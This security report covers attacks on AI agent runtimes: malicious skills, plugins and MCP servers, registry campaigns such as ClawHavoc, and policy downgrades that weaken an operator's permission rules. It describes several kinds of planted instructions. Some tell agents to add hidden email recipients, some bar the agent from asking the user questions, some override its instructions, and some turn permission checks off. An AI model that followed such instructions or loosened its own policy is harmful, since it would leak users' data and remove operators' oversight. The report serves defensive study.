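# Compromised capability packages and policy downgrade attacks on agent runtimes

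## What an agent runtime loads and what its policy controls

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the agent runtime, that acts on the model's output by reading files, running commands and sending requests over the network. A runtime comes with some built-in tools, and people extend it by installing capability packages that someone else wrote. Each package gives the agent a new ability and usually comes from a registry, or marketplace, which is a public or private catalogue similar to an app store. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, sets a policy, which is the set of rules and modes that determine which actions the agent may take, which need approval and which the runtime refuses.

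An attacker can target this arrangement in two ways. One is to get the runtime to load a malicious or altered package. The other is a policy downgrade, which makes the agent run under weaker rules than the operator chose. Both resemble older attacks on ordinary software, where attackers have long poisoned shared libraries and forced network connections to use outdated protocol versions. Agent packages differ in that much of their content can be prose, which the model reads and may follow.

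### One tool call

When a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, the model may change a file and then need to see the project's tests run. A language model cannot run anything itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the command shell) and its arguments. The runtime checks the call against the policy before running anything, and if the policy requires approval, it shows the developer a prompt. Anthropic's guide to permissions includes an example of this prompt, with the command, the description "Run the test suite" and four possible answers. A plain yes or no applies only to that call. The other two answers approve the call and also change the policy. One saves a rule so that the runtime no longer prompts for that kind of command, and the other assigns later reviews to a second model.

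After approval, the runtime's own code or a package's code carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model as text. The runtime handles enforcement throughout. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but do not change what the runtime allows.

### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The server can run on the developer's machine or on someone else's. A plugin is a bundle that can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands the runtime executes at set points, such as before every tool call.

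| Package | Code | Text the model reads | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Any scripts in the folder | The instructions and a short description | Name, description, any hooks it declares |
| Plugin | Hooks and the programs of bundled servers | Instructions and tool descriptions of whatever it bundles | Name, version, author, list of contents |
| MCP server | The server program | Tool descriptions and the results that tools return | Tool names, the inputs each tool accepts, connection details |

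The description belongs in both columns. A registry uses it as a catalogue entry, but the model also reads it to choose a tool, so whoever writes it has some influence over the model before any code runs.

The code, text and metadata in a package can each do harm in a different way. Code acts directly. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hook from a plugin or skill runs with the operator's own privileges. Text has no privileges and works only by steering a model that can make tool calls. Metadata misleads any person or program that bases a decision on it.

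### A formal description of a package

A runtime that is to decide about packages needs a description to reason over. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, give a formal one. Their subject is robots, and they tested their framework only in simulation, but the description carries over to software agents with little change. A capability package *C* has eight fields:

*C* = (name, interface, preconditions, postconditions, permissions, risk, rollback, environment profile)

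The name identifies the package, and the interface specifies its inputs, its outputs and how to invoke it. Preconditions must hold before the package runs, and postconditions should hold afterwards. The permissions field states what authority the package needs, and the risk field states how dangerous it is to run. The rollback field states whether and how the runtime can reverse the action. The environment profile limits where the package may run, for example only in simulation, or on a real robot with approval. The paper's sample package grasps an object. Its preconditions are that the object is in view and the arm is ready, and its postcondition is that the object is secured. It requires a manipulation permission, has medium risk, and rolls back by releasing and retracting.

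Qin and colleagues separate three roles. The agent proposes, the package defines what can run, and a governance layer decides what may run now. That layer first uses the package's declared fields and the current policy to check whether the package is admissible. It then checks the particular request, which it can allow, modify, deny or pass to a human.

All of this depends on the fields being true. Qin and colleagues take them as given and do not discuss who fills them in, but for a package from a registry it is almost certainly the author. A malicious author has an incentive to declare a low risk and list fewer permissions than the code will use. The admission check would not detect this, because it compares the declaration with the policy and does not examine the code. In *AgenticOS*, which proposes an operating system for agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by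 assuming that manifests (the files that declare what an agent needs) and registration data come from a trusted management plane. That assumption may be reasonable for a company with a private registry, but it is harder to justify for a public one.

### Rules, modes and the sandbox

Policies in Claude Code consist mainly of three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An operator who denies a whole family of commands therefore cannot use a narrower allow rule to permit one of them. The same rules apply to packages, so an operator can deny every tool of an MCP server or only one.

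Rules for shell commands have a known weakness. They match the command's text, so a rule may miss the same program invoked in a different form, and Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The sandbox partly fills this gap by using the operating system to limit which files and network destinations shell commands, and any processes they start, can access, however the command is worded. Anthropic says the sandbox applies only to shell commands, so it would seem not to cover a program that the runtime starts as an MCP server. The sandbox also depends partly on the permission rules, because the runtime merges their file paths and domains into the sandbox's configuration. Losing a deny rule can therefore also remove a sandbox limit.

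Approval modes set the baseline, and rules apply on top of it. In Manual mode, the runtime asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode accepts file edits in the working directory without asking. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier model reviews actions in the developer's place. A bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, but deny rules hold in every mode, including this one. Ordinary use can therefore involve very few human approvals, so a downgrade must be measured against the settings the particular operator chose rather than against a generic cautious setup.

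Where the runtime finds all this is a separate matter. Anthropic lists five levels, from the strongest down:

1. managed settings, which an administrator deploys across an organisation;
2. options on the command line, for one session;
3. a developer's personal file for one project;
4. the project's shared file, which travels with the repository;
5. the user's own file, for all projects.

When two levels give different values for a single setting, such as the starting mode, the runtime usually uses the higher level's value. It combines lists of rules from all levels instead, so each level can add deny rules but can't cancel those from another level.

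The shared project file needs the most care, because anyone who can write to the repository can change it. Claude Code applies the file's deny and ask rules immediately, since these only restrict what the agent can do. In an interactive session, it applies the allow rules only after the developer agrees to trust the folder. Progent, a research system described in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), likewise lets any policy update made without approval only shrink the set of possible actions. Other products may handle these rules differently.

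### From author to update

Between its author and its effects a package passes through seven steps, and the operator has to trust somebody at each one.

First, the author uploads the package to a registry. The operator must trust both the author and the security of the author's account, because anyone who steals the account can publish through it. The registry may then review the package, in which case the operator also trusts the registry's staff and scanners. Registries differ in how closely they review packages. Next, a developer, or in some setups the agent, picks a package from a list of names and descriptions. The author supplies most of this information, and the registry decides how to rank it.

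At installation, the runtime fetches the files, and the operator relies on the registry's servers to deliver the same bytes that the reviewers saw. An administrator can limit the available sources beforehand. In Claude Code, for example, managed settings can restrict which marketplaces developers may add, according to Anthropic. An agent's existing approvals may not reflect the capabilities it has just gained. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which proposes cryptographic certificates for agents, describes an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests that then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. According to the paper, the agent's credentials would stay valid under every existing framework.

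When a runtime loads a package, it adds the package's descriptions to the model's context, activates its hooks and starts its servers. The operator trusts the runtime to load only what was installed. Some packages are loaded without passing through a registry. A repository can contain skills, server definitions and a list of plugins to enable, and the operator is then trusting whoever maintains the repository.

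During use, the operator depends on the model to make sensible calls and on the policy to block the others. The policy can allow much more than the task needs. Zhao and colleagues describe a user who authorises an agent to organise experimental results and write a summary, while the agent's process can also read other files, open network connections and start further programs. A poisoned package gets this extra access too.

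When a package is updated, the operator has to trust its author again, often based on the first approval. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), another paper on robots, argues that producing a new version should be separate from admitting it into the running system. A version that does its task better may still need wider permissions than the old one, or act in ways that the existing policy does not cover. With automatic updates, the author's decision to release a version also admits it into the running system.

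### Three forms of policy downgrade

Fei and colleagues base their formal analysis on the denied set, which contains every action that a deny rule or the sandbox refuses under the policy in force. A policy becomes weaker if the denied set loses even one action, however many new ones it gains. This measure misses approval prompts. The runtime holds an action that needs approval until somebody answers, rather than refusing it, so removing the prompt leaves the denied set unchanged. An operator who reads the prompts still loses the chance to refuse the action. Policy downgrade has no settled definition in the literature, but a usable one has to cover any change, replay or fallback that the operator did not authorise and that removes either an action from the denied set or an approval prompt. Fei and colleagues write about policy rewriting, which is one form of policy downgrade.

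Someone can rewrite a policy by deleting a deny rule, which shrinks the set of denied actions, or by adding a broad allow rule, which mostly removes approval prompts. The runtime then enforces the changed policy file. Fei and colleagues showed that a party authorized only to answer prompts could rewrite the policy through its answers.

Selecting a weaker mode or policy source does not change the rules themselves. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepted bypass mode from any settings file before version 2.1.257, including one in a repository. Project files can no longer turn it on. Fallback also changes the source, as when a runtime fails to read one policy file and continues with the others.

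In a rollback attack, an attacker presents an outdated policy, package or runtime as the current one. An old policy may still carry a valid signature because the operator once issued it. A signature on the rules can therefore expose an unauthorised rewrite, but it doesn't detect a change of mode or the replay of an old signed policy.

Any of the three can go unnoticed. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, attributes this to the policy being the authority, which leaves the system no independent way to detect that the policy is too permissive. Operators also loosen their own policies on purpose, and the result may look the same on disk.

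### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Agent runtimes are well placed to become one because they can write to the operator's settings, read the operator's files and start programs, and they take requests from a model that reads text from strangers. In the case Fei and colleagues studied, a remote service with no access to the operator's files gets the runtime to change the policy for it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* finds the same problem in a combination of defences, where a host program restores network access inside an otherwise restrictive runtime. The paper also identifies a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every access should be checked.

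The deputy also connects the two attacks. A plugin can include a hook that answers approval prompts, so installing the plugin adds a party to the permission system. A skill in a cloned repository can bring such a hook too. Claude Code also accepts extensions that Anthropic calls mods. If the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. One bad package may therefore be enough to weaken the policy. Under the weaker policy, a package that could previously do little may read secrets or reach the network, and the agent may be able to install other packages without asking anyone.

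Uninstalling the first package does not necessarily undo its changes to the rules. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code stores each rule without recording who wrote it, so once a plugin is gone, the runtime cannot find or undo the plugin's change.

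## How malicious packages reach an agent and what they do there

Public registries accept uploads from almost anyone, so attackers rarely need to break into a system to get a package onto someone else's agent. They usually publish the package and wait for a person or an agent to install it. Much of the evidence comes from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026. According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, ClawHub at first let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish packages.

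### Useful functions and borrowed names

The simplest way to disguise a malicious package is to give it a function that people want. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculator skill with a script that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Another skill in the paper's collection copied a legitimate one for PowerPoint files. The text was 98.3% identical, but three added lines told the agent to run a backup script, which sent the user's files to the attacker. Someone who tried the copy would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

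Attackers give packages lookalike names so that users mistake them for something they already trust. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) lists 28 packages that imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool. A few misspelled the tool's name by one letter, which catches people who mistype. Most added a random suffix to the correct name, which is more likely to catch people who pick the wrong entry from a list. One publisher in Liu and colleagues' data produced 85 skills across 15 industries, each posing as a different company brand. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, including an assurance that credentials never left the machine, but they downloaded and ran the attacker's code.

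An official-looking scope is harder to recognize as false, because users tend to read the scope, the prefix before a package's name (such as @openclaw), as proof of who published it. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reported in June that researchers at Manifold Security had found 23 plugins under the @openclaw and @clawhub scopes that belonged to unrelated accounts and could execute code. ClawHub had a documented rule about who may use a scope but did not enforce it consistently, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* places the gap among packages already in the registry and reports that ClawHub made changes after the disclosure. Manifold found no outright malicious code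 in the plugins, but their owners could have added some in a later update, which would have reached everyone who had trusted the prefix.

### Getting found and getting chosen

A package's author can also influence whether people find it in the first place. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this on 100 skills from ClawHub by changing only SKILL.md, the file that holds a skill's description and instructions. Two of their results, 86% and 77.6%, are easy to misread.

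The 86% figure concerns search ranking. Many registries convert each query and each skill's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rank skills by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Saha and colleagues used an automated procedure to compose a short string of words for each skill, about 1% of the file's length, that moved the skill's embedding closer to that of a query such as "email" or "tax". With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. This figure compares two versions of the same skill, so it doesn't measure how often an altered skill outranks its competitors. When ranked against the twenty leading skills in the same category, 80% of the altered skills reached the top ten. An average unaltered skill from that group would do so about half the time, so the alteration helps, but by less than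 the 80% suggests.

Registries may also take popularity into account. Saha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a score modelled on ClawHub's:

*score* = word match + embedding match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm, each further download counts for less than the one before. When given 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, the altered skills outranked the baseline in 74% of cases. In another test, the altered skills started with no downloads. They won 94% of comparisons at launch and 40% an hour later, presumably because the unaltered skills had gathered downloads in the meantime.

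The 77.6% figure measures the agent's choice among skills that a search has returned. Saha and colleagues showed an agent two skills that did the same thing and differed only by one sentence in the description. The extra sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to choose it, or claimed that it was actively maintained or trustworthy. Over 2,000 trials with each of four models, the agent picked the skill with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Exaggeration and direct commands worked best. Real choices often involve more than two candidates, and the researchers caution that other agents and models may choose differently. They also tested search and selection separately, so multiplying the two figures does not give the chance that an attack succeeds at both.

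Honest authors also have reasons to write boastful descriptions. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) compares skill selection to the way app selection directs traffic and revenue among competing apps. A boastful description is therefore weak evidence of malice, but the same paper notes that hardly anything checks why an agent selected a skill.

### What a loaded package can do

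Scripts are the most familiar way for a loaded package to do harm. They can read the keys and passwords that developers keep in files and environment variables, send them to an outside server, or download more code. A few of the skills that Liu and colleagues found attacked the agent runtime itself. One used Claude Code's hooks to observe every tool call and send the results elsewhere. Another routed all the agent's model requests through the attacker's server, which exposed every prompt and any code or document in it. It also ran the agent with its permission checks off. Two skills stayed dormant until they received a codeword.

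Attackers mostly use a package's metadata to hide what the rest of the package does. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 115 did something that a reader could not have inferred from the public description, most often contacting an undisclosed network address. But metadata can also cause harm directly. One skill included connection details for an MCP server that pointed every installer's agent to the attacker's workspace. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another skill whose logo file contained a script that collected cookies and other stored browser data when the agent's interface displayed the image.

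Malicious instructions differ from ordinary malware because the agent itself performs the harmful act, with the user's permissions. One email skill in Liu and colleagues' collection instructed the agent to add a hidden recipient to outgoing messages without asking or telling the user. When the user asks for an email, a model that follows these instructions produces a normal call to the mail tool with one extra address. The user has already allowed the agent to send mail, so the runtime may have no basis for blocking the call. No malicious program runs, and a virus scanner looking for one would find only a few lines of English.

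The policy still limits what such instructions can achieve, but they can interfere with the remaining human checks. One skill, disguised as a Slack integration, contained instructions forbidding the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. Another was described as a safety aid that made the agent truthful, and its text included a claim that nothing could override it.

Written instructions are less reliable for the attacker than a script, because a model may ignore or refuse them. However, writing them takes no programming, and Liu and colleagues put the effort closer to that of a phishing email than an exploit. In their data, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in executable code. The first figure overstates how much the attacks depend on persuading the model, because SKILL.md can also contain commands for the agent to run. The techniques they class as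 instruction-level make up 33.1%.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early 2026 an attack on ClawHub used many of these disguises at once. The registry opened that January and held fewer than 2,000 skills during the month, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Antiy dates the first malicious upload, a supposed trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, to 27 January. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

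The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent in his work. According to Koi's report, which is written in the agent's voice, the agent was the first to ask who had vetted the skills it was installing. Yomtov and the agent then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi attributes 335 of these, which used nearly identical methods, to one campaign.

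The attackers tricked users into installing malware rather than exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw. They wrote long, professional documentation for each skill, 500 to 700 lines by Antiy's account, and probably had a language model write it. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", they claimed that the skill needed a helper program. They gave Windows users a link to a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot look inside, and Mac users a command to paste into the terminal.

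On Windows the malware was a trojan that records keystrokes. On Macs it was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. According to Koi, it steals stored passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets. Antiy found that it shows a fake dialog box to get the user's system password. About a third of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, which fits the aim of theft. Most of the rest posed as YouTube utilities, finance trackers, prediction-market bots, automatic updaters or links to Google Workspace.

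It is less clear whether the false instructions were meant for people or for agents. Antiy treats the attack as a variant of ClickFix, an older trick in which a web page persuades people to run a command that supposedly fixes a problem. Koi's report suggests that an agent would follow the same instructions because they look reasonable. If Antiy is right, ClawHavoc was largely conventional social engineering in a new marketplace, and approval prompts on the agent would have done little to stop it, because the victim ran the command outside the agent.

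The six malicious skills outside the campaign were more varied. Two contained working code for searching prediction markets, and in the middle of that code was a backdoor that opened during normal use. Three required a fake authentication tool. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, with its stored credentials, to an outside address.

OpenClaw's maintainers removed many of the skills by hand, and the project published an advisory on 3 February. Its founder, Peter Steinberger, added a function that hides a skill once three different users have reported it. Antiy considered these steps necessary but far from sufficient, and on 5 February it could still reach 60 malicious packages from one uploader. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, used hightower6eu as a case study of a publisher operating openly. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto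 Networks, reports that ClawHub then arranged for VirusTotal to screen published skills.

More than three months after the disclosure, Unit 42 found that the server behind the Mac malware was still active and that new skills were still using it. Copies also survived outside ClawHub. Chen and colleagues found a trading skill in a public GitHub repository that contacts an address on Koi's list for ClawHavoc. Maintainers banned the publisher after someone reported the skill, but the code kept spreading through forks, which are independent copies of a repository.

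### The study that confirmed 157 malicious skills

Koi says that Yomtov validated every finding, but does not explain in detail how it decided that a skill was malicious. Liu and colleagues documented each step of their search. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which compile their catalogues from public GitHub repositories. They first looked for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords. They used text-matching rules for this, and also a language model for the instructions. This search left 4,287 candidates.

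They then ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. They saw warning signs in 762 candidates, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside address. Two researchers independently reviewed each of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, which required both to judge the skill at least probably malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with alarming functions, such as programs for testing network security. The registries later removed all 157, which gives the classification some outside support.

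The confirmed skills contained 632 separate harmful elements, about four per skill. The shares below are of these elements, not of skills.

| Technique | Findings | Share of 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 | 25.2% |
| Steering the agent's decisions | 119 | 18.8% |
| Collecting keys and tokens | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding the agent's instructions | 39 | 6.2% |
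| Leaking the agent's context or other data | 35 | 5.5% |
| Seven other techniques | 82 | 13.0% |

The researchers rated 39.9% of the findings critical, 32.0% high, 27.8% medium and almost none low. These ratings are a poor guide to how sophisticated a skill is, because a crude skill that only downloads and runs a program gets a critical rating, while elaborate skills add several supporting techniques that are rated lower.

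The attackers in the data fall into two groups. The larger group, with 110 skills, downloads outside code and mostly steals data. The smaller group, with 16 skills, overrides the agent's instructions and tries to control what it does. Only eight skills do both, far fewer than expected by chance. However, the publisher with the 85 fake brands accounts for 54.1% of the malicious skills and 58.5% of the findings, so these proportions partly reflect one attacker's template.

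The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, and a one-minute run can miss malware that waits before acting. They report that 99.6% of the skills their method flags as malicious really are, but they measured this on an easy test, with malicious examples from their own confirmed set and harmless ones from skills that had raised no suspicion.

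The true number of malicious skills remains very uncertain. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and 93.2% contained triggers that the test had not set off, such as a condition that holds only on certain machines. In an appendix, the researchers call these skills dormant malware, but in the main text they say only that the skills contain dormant triggers. If the skills are malware and the sample is typical, the collection held about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4% of the total. That seems a strong conclusion, since nobody had seen these skills do harm and plenty of legitimate software also behaves differently under different conditions.

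### Leaks from carelessness and leaks by design

A package can expose its user's secrets even if its developer meant no harm. Chen and colleagues examined which skills leak passwords, keys and other credentials, and tried to determine whether the leaks were intentional. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a SkillsMP snapshot from 12 February 2026, then filtered for credential-related text and code, which left 3,156 candidates.

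The researchers ran each candidate in Claude Code with marked fake credentials, three times in normal use and three times with hostile text in the material the skill had to process. They found suspicious behaviour in 1,427 skills. Three reviewers then compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and judged 907 harmless, 437 negligent and 83 malicious. A skill that sent a key to a service counted as harmless if doing so was declared and necessary. The 520 negligent or malicious skills made up 3.1% of the sample, and 84% of them were negligent.

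The most common mistake, accounting for 73.5% of the 1,371 negligent issues, was leaving in debugging statements that print keys or tokens. In ordinary software, such output might only appear on a developer's screen, but an agent runtime captures it and passes it to the model. Someone who can add text to the model's input may then be able to make it repeat the credential. In 237 of the 437 negligent skills, the leak did not occur consistently in normal use but did occur when the input included hostile text. An attacker can exploit these skills without publishing a package.

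Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their published files. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI coding assistance in the project histories of 72% of these skills, and they suggest that the assistants spread the practice. The figure alone can't show this, because AI assistance may be just as common among skills without the problem.

Just over half of the 337 issues in the malicious skills were ways to take remote control of a machine, and about a third were attempts to disguise code. More than a third of these skills combined several techniques. SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, but carelessly leaked credentials were harder to remove. Authors deleted them from their repositories after the disclosure, but anyone could still read them in more than 50 independent forks. The researchers labelled skills malicious or careless by judging intent, which they acknowledge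 is subjective, although their reviewers mostly agreed.

### How common malicious packages are

The available counts come from different collections and dates.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 from two catalogues of GitHub repositories | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
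| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's history, including removed packages | 1,184 | Not known |
| Chen and colleagues | 12 February | 17,022 sampled from SkillsMP | 83 | 0.5% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 8% |

The three counts for ClawHub are consistent with one another. Koi first counted the packages that were online at the time of its audit. Antiy counted a few days later and included packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Antiy also defined the ClawHavoc campaign more broadly, including the prediction-market backdoor and the weather tool, which Koi treats as separate. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 90% of the packages.

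Most of the 1,184 malicious packages are no longer among the 3,498 skills that Antiy found on ClawHub after the removals, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives about a third, doesn't show what share of skills were malicious. The count of 472 malicious skills attributed to the security company SlowMist can't be converted into a rate either, because it has no total. In Koi's update, the number of malicious skills more than doubled while their share fell, because the registry had grown even faster. By April the registry held nearly 50,000 skills, according to Tencent.

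Koi's 12% is about 75 times the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found, and one publisher accounts for more than half of the cases behind the lower figure. Koi audited a single registry with open uploads while one campaign was flooding it. Without that campaign's 335 skills, six malicious ones remain among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the lower figure. Liu and colleagues covered a large number of public repositories that the catalogues had collected automatically, and many of the authors may never have thought about a registry. They did this in January, and ClawHavoc's main wave came on the 31st. Their test could have missed such skills anyway, because a skill that only asks a person to install a helper program may do nothing suspicious in a container. Koi's figure therefore describes a registry under attack, while the lower one describes the wider supply of public skills in a quieter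 period.

Chen and colleagues found a higher rate on SkillsMP (0.5%) than Liu and colleagues had (0.19%), even though Chen's team searched only for problems with credentials. The later date of Chen's study may explain part of the gap, since copies of ClawHavoc skills had begun to circulate on GitHub. Chen's team also ran each skill through a real agent, allowing two minutes per skill.

Much higher percentages usually cover security problems in general, not only malicious skills. Saha and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Snyk that found critical issues in 13.4% of skills, and a study that found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. Both figures can include careless programming, which VirusTotal separates from deliberate malice.

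The probability that a given installation is malicious depends on what people install, so none of these shares measures it. The 60 malicious packages that Antiy could still reach had 14,285 downloads in total, about 240 each. That is less than half the average of 579 that Saha and colleagues estimated for ClawHub skills in April, but the malicious packages had been online for only a few days.

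## Packages that change after they have been approved

These counts classify packages as malicious or harmless on a particular date. A harmless package can become malicious later, and an approval given before the change often stays in force. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a system checks something once and later uses it without confirming that it hasn't changed.

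A skill can change after it has been scanned but before a user installs it. Orca Security explains that a marketplace's website displays a skill's description, install count and verdicts from several scanners, while the installer usually fetches the skill from GitHub. If the author has edited the repository since the scan, the user installs a version that the scanners haven't checked.

A hash can reveal some changes made after approval. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and altering even one character produces a different one. If the reviewers record the hash of the files they examined, the runtime can compute it again before loading the package and refuse anything that doesn't match. The comparison covers only files that the runtime has, and it can't distinguish a harmful change from a bug fix.

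### A harmful update from the author

An author can get a harmless version of a package approved and then publish a harmful one, and an honest maintainer can let in a harmful change by mistake. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which summarises a white paper by the company Noma Security, mentions an attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The attacker used GitHub to submit a change to the assistant's code editor extension, containing instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

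An author can plan the switch from the start. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes one such campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July 2026, an account called karli-paperclip copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a name close to the real one. Three days later, skills.sh showed the first installs. The skill files were still unchanged, so a reviewer that day would have been right to call them harmless.

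On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to Paperclip's server program in the copied repository but did not change the skills. On 11 July, the attacker changed the skills by placing the same altered installation guide in seven folders. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and instructed the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That program searched up to 127 places on the machine for passwords, keys and access tokens and sent the attacker whatever it found. On 30 July, the attacker also made the download run automatically when someone installed the altered Paperclip.

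The guide's location made it easy to overlook. Agents read a skill's main file first and open its other files only when a task needs them, which saves space in the model's context. The main files described legitimate tasks, and the agent would open the guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several of the skills also directed the agent to another skill in the family, which pointed to the guide.

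A hash of each skill's whole folder would have revealed the change of 11 July if someone had recorded the earlier hash and the runtime had compared the two. A hash of the main file alone might have missed it. The folder hash would not have covered the code the attacker added to the server program five days earlier, because that code was elsewhere in the repository. Nor would it have covered the program on the attacker's server, which the attacker could replace at any time.

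The same attacker was caught much sooner on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages. Security researchers spotted one malicious package there in under two hours and another within an hour. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days, until Zenity Labs noticed them and reported them to Vercel and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Both companies removed the material within 12 hours. These times somewhat overstate PyPI's advantage, since its two packages still recorded downloads until 26 July. The packages also contained the credential-stealing code itself, which is probably easier for a scanner to recognise than a paragraph of installation advice.

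Zenity sells security for AI agents, but its account has some outside support. Public vulnerability records exist for the two PyPI packages, and an Internet Archive capture shows the skills on the registry's trending list on 11 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in an empty package, and Zenity says attackers were keeping these names for later.

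### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of Paperclip skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's warning that this figure counts downloads, not victims. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected.

The total of 1.7 million installs adds up the counters of several skills, which people seem to have installed together. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills on the trending list showed a total of 46,600, so the six counters must have been nearly equal. Later in the campaign, individual counters were near 300,000. The 1.7 million may therefore represent about 300,000 installs of the whole set. The number of people could be lower, because one person can install the set several times and automated build systems may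 reinstall their tools on every run.

Some of the installs also took place before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Even after that date, an agent could have the skill without opening the installation guide. Zenity Labs therefore advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and treating an installation alone as an exposure to investigate. The attacker may also have inflated the install counter. One skill already showed 2,264 installs three days after its repository was created, which is a lot for an unknown copy.

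### Someone else takes over the repository

A registry entry is often little more than an address, and someone else can take over that address without the entry changing. CraftedSignal (2026) describes how this happens on GitHub. When a repository's owner renames their account, the old username becomes available. An attacker can then register it and create a new repository at the old address. The marketplace still points there, so the next person to install the skill receives the attacker's files. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and the marketplace entry may still show the original owner's reputation.

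CraftedSignal reports that 121 skills in seven repositories were vulnerable to this. That averages about 17 per repository, so a single abandoned username can be valuable to an attacker.

The security startup AIR gives much larger figures. Its September 2026 post, *Plugin4Shell*, summarises the company's earlier study of such takeovers, called SkillJacking, in one sentence. It states that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It is unclear from this sentence whether criminals or AIR's own researchers took over the repositories, so the figures could describe either a large attack or the number of agents exposed in a test. AIR also doesn't explain in the post how it counted the agents. CraftedSignal's account supports the general takeover method, but both figures are AIR's own.

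AIR has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells a product that *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes as a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers.

After a takeover, the new owner can replace the files that reviewers examined under the previous owner at any time. A hash from the original review would reveal replaced files but not the change of owner, and the new owner could leave the files untouched for months to avoid attention. The hash is also useless if the installer accepts whatever the address currently serves, or if the runtime compares the hashes badly, as AIR says four major coding agents did.

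### Instructions that the package fetches later

Some packages can change what they do without any change to their files, because they send the agent to a web page for further instructions. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which was advertised as a way to build a company's web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.

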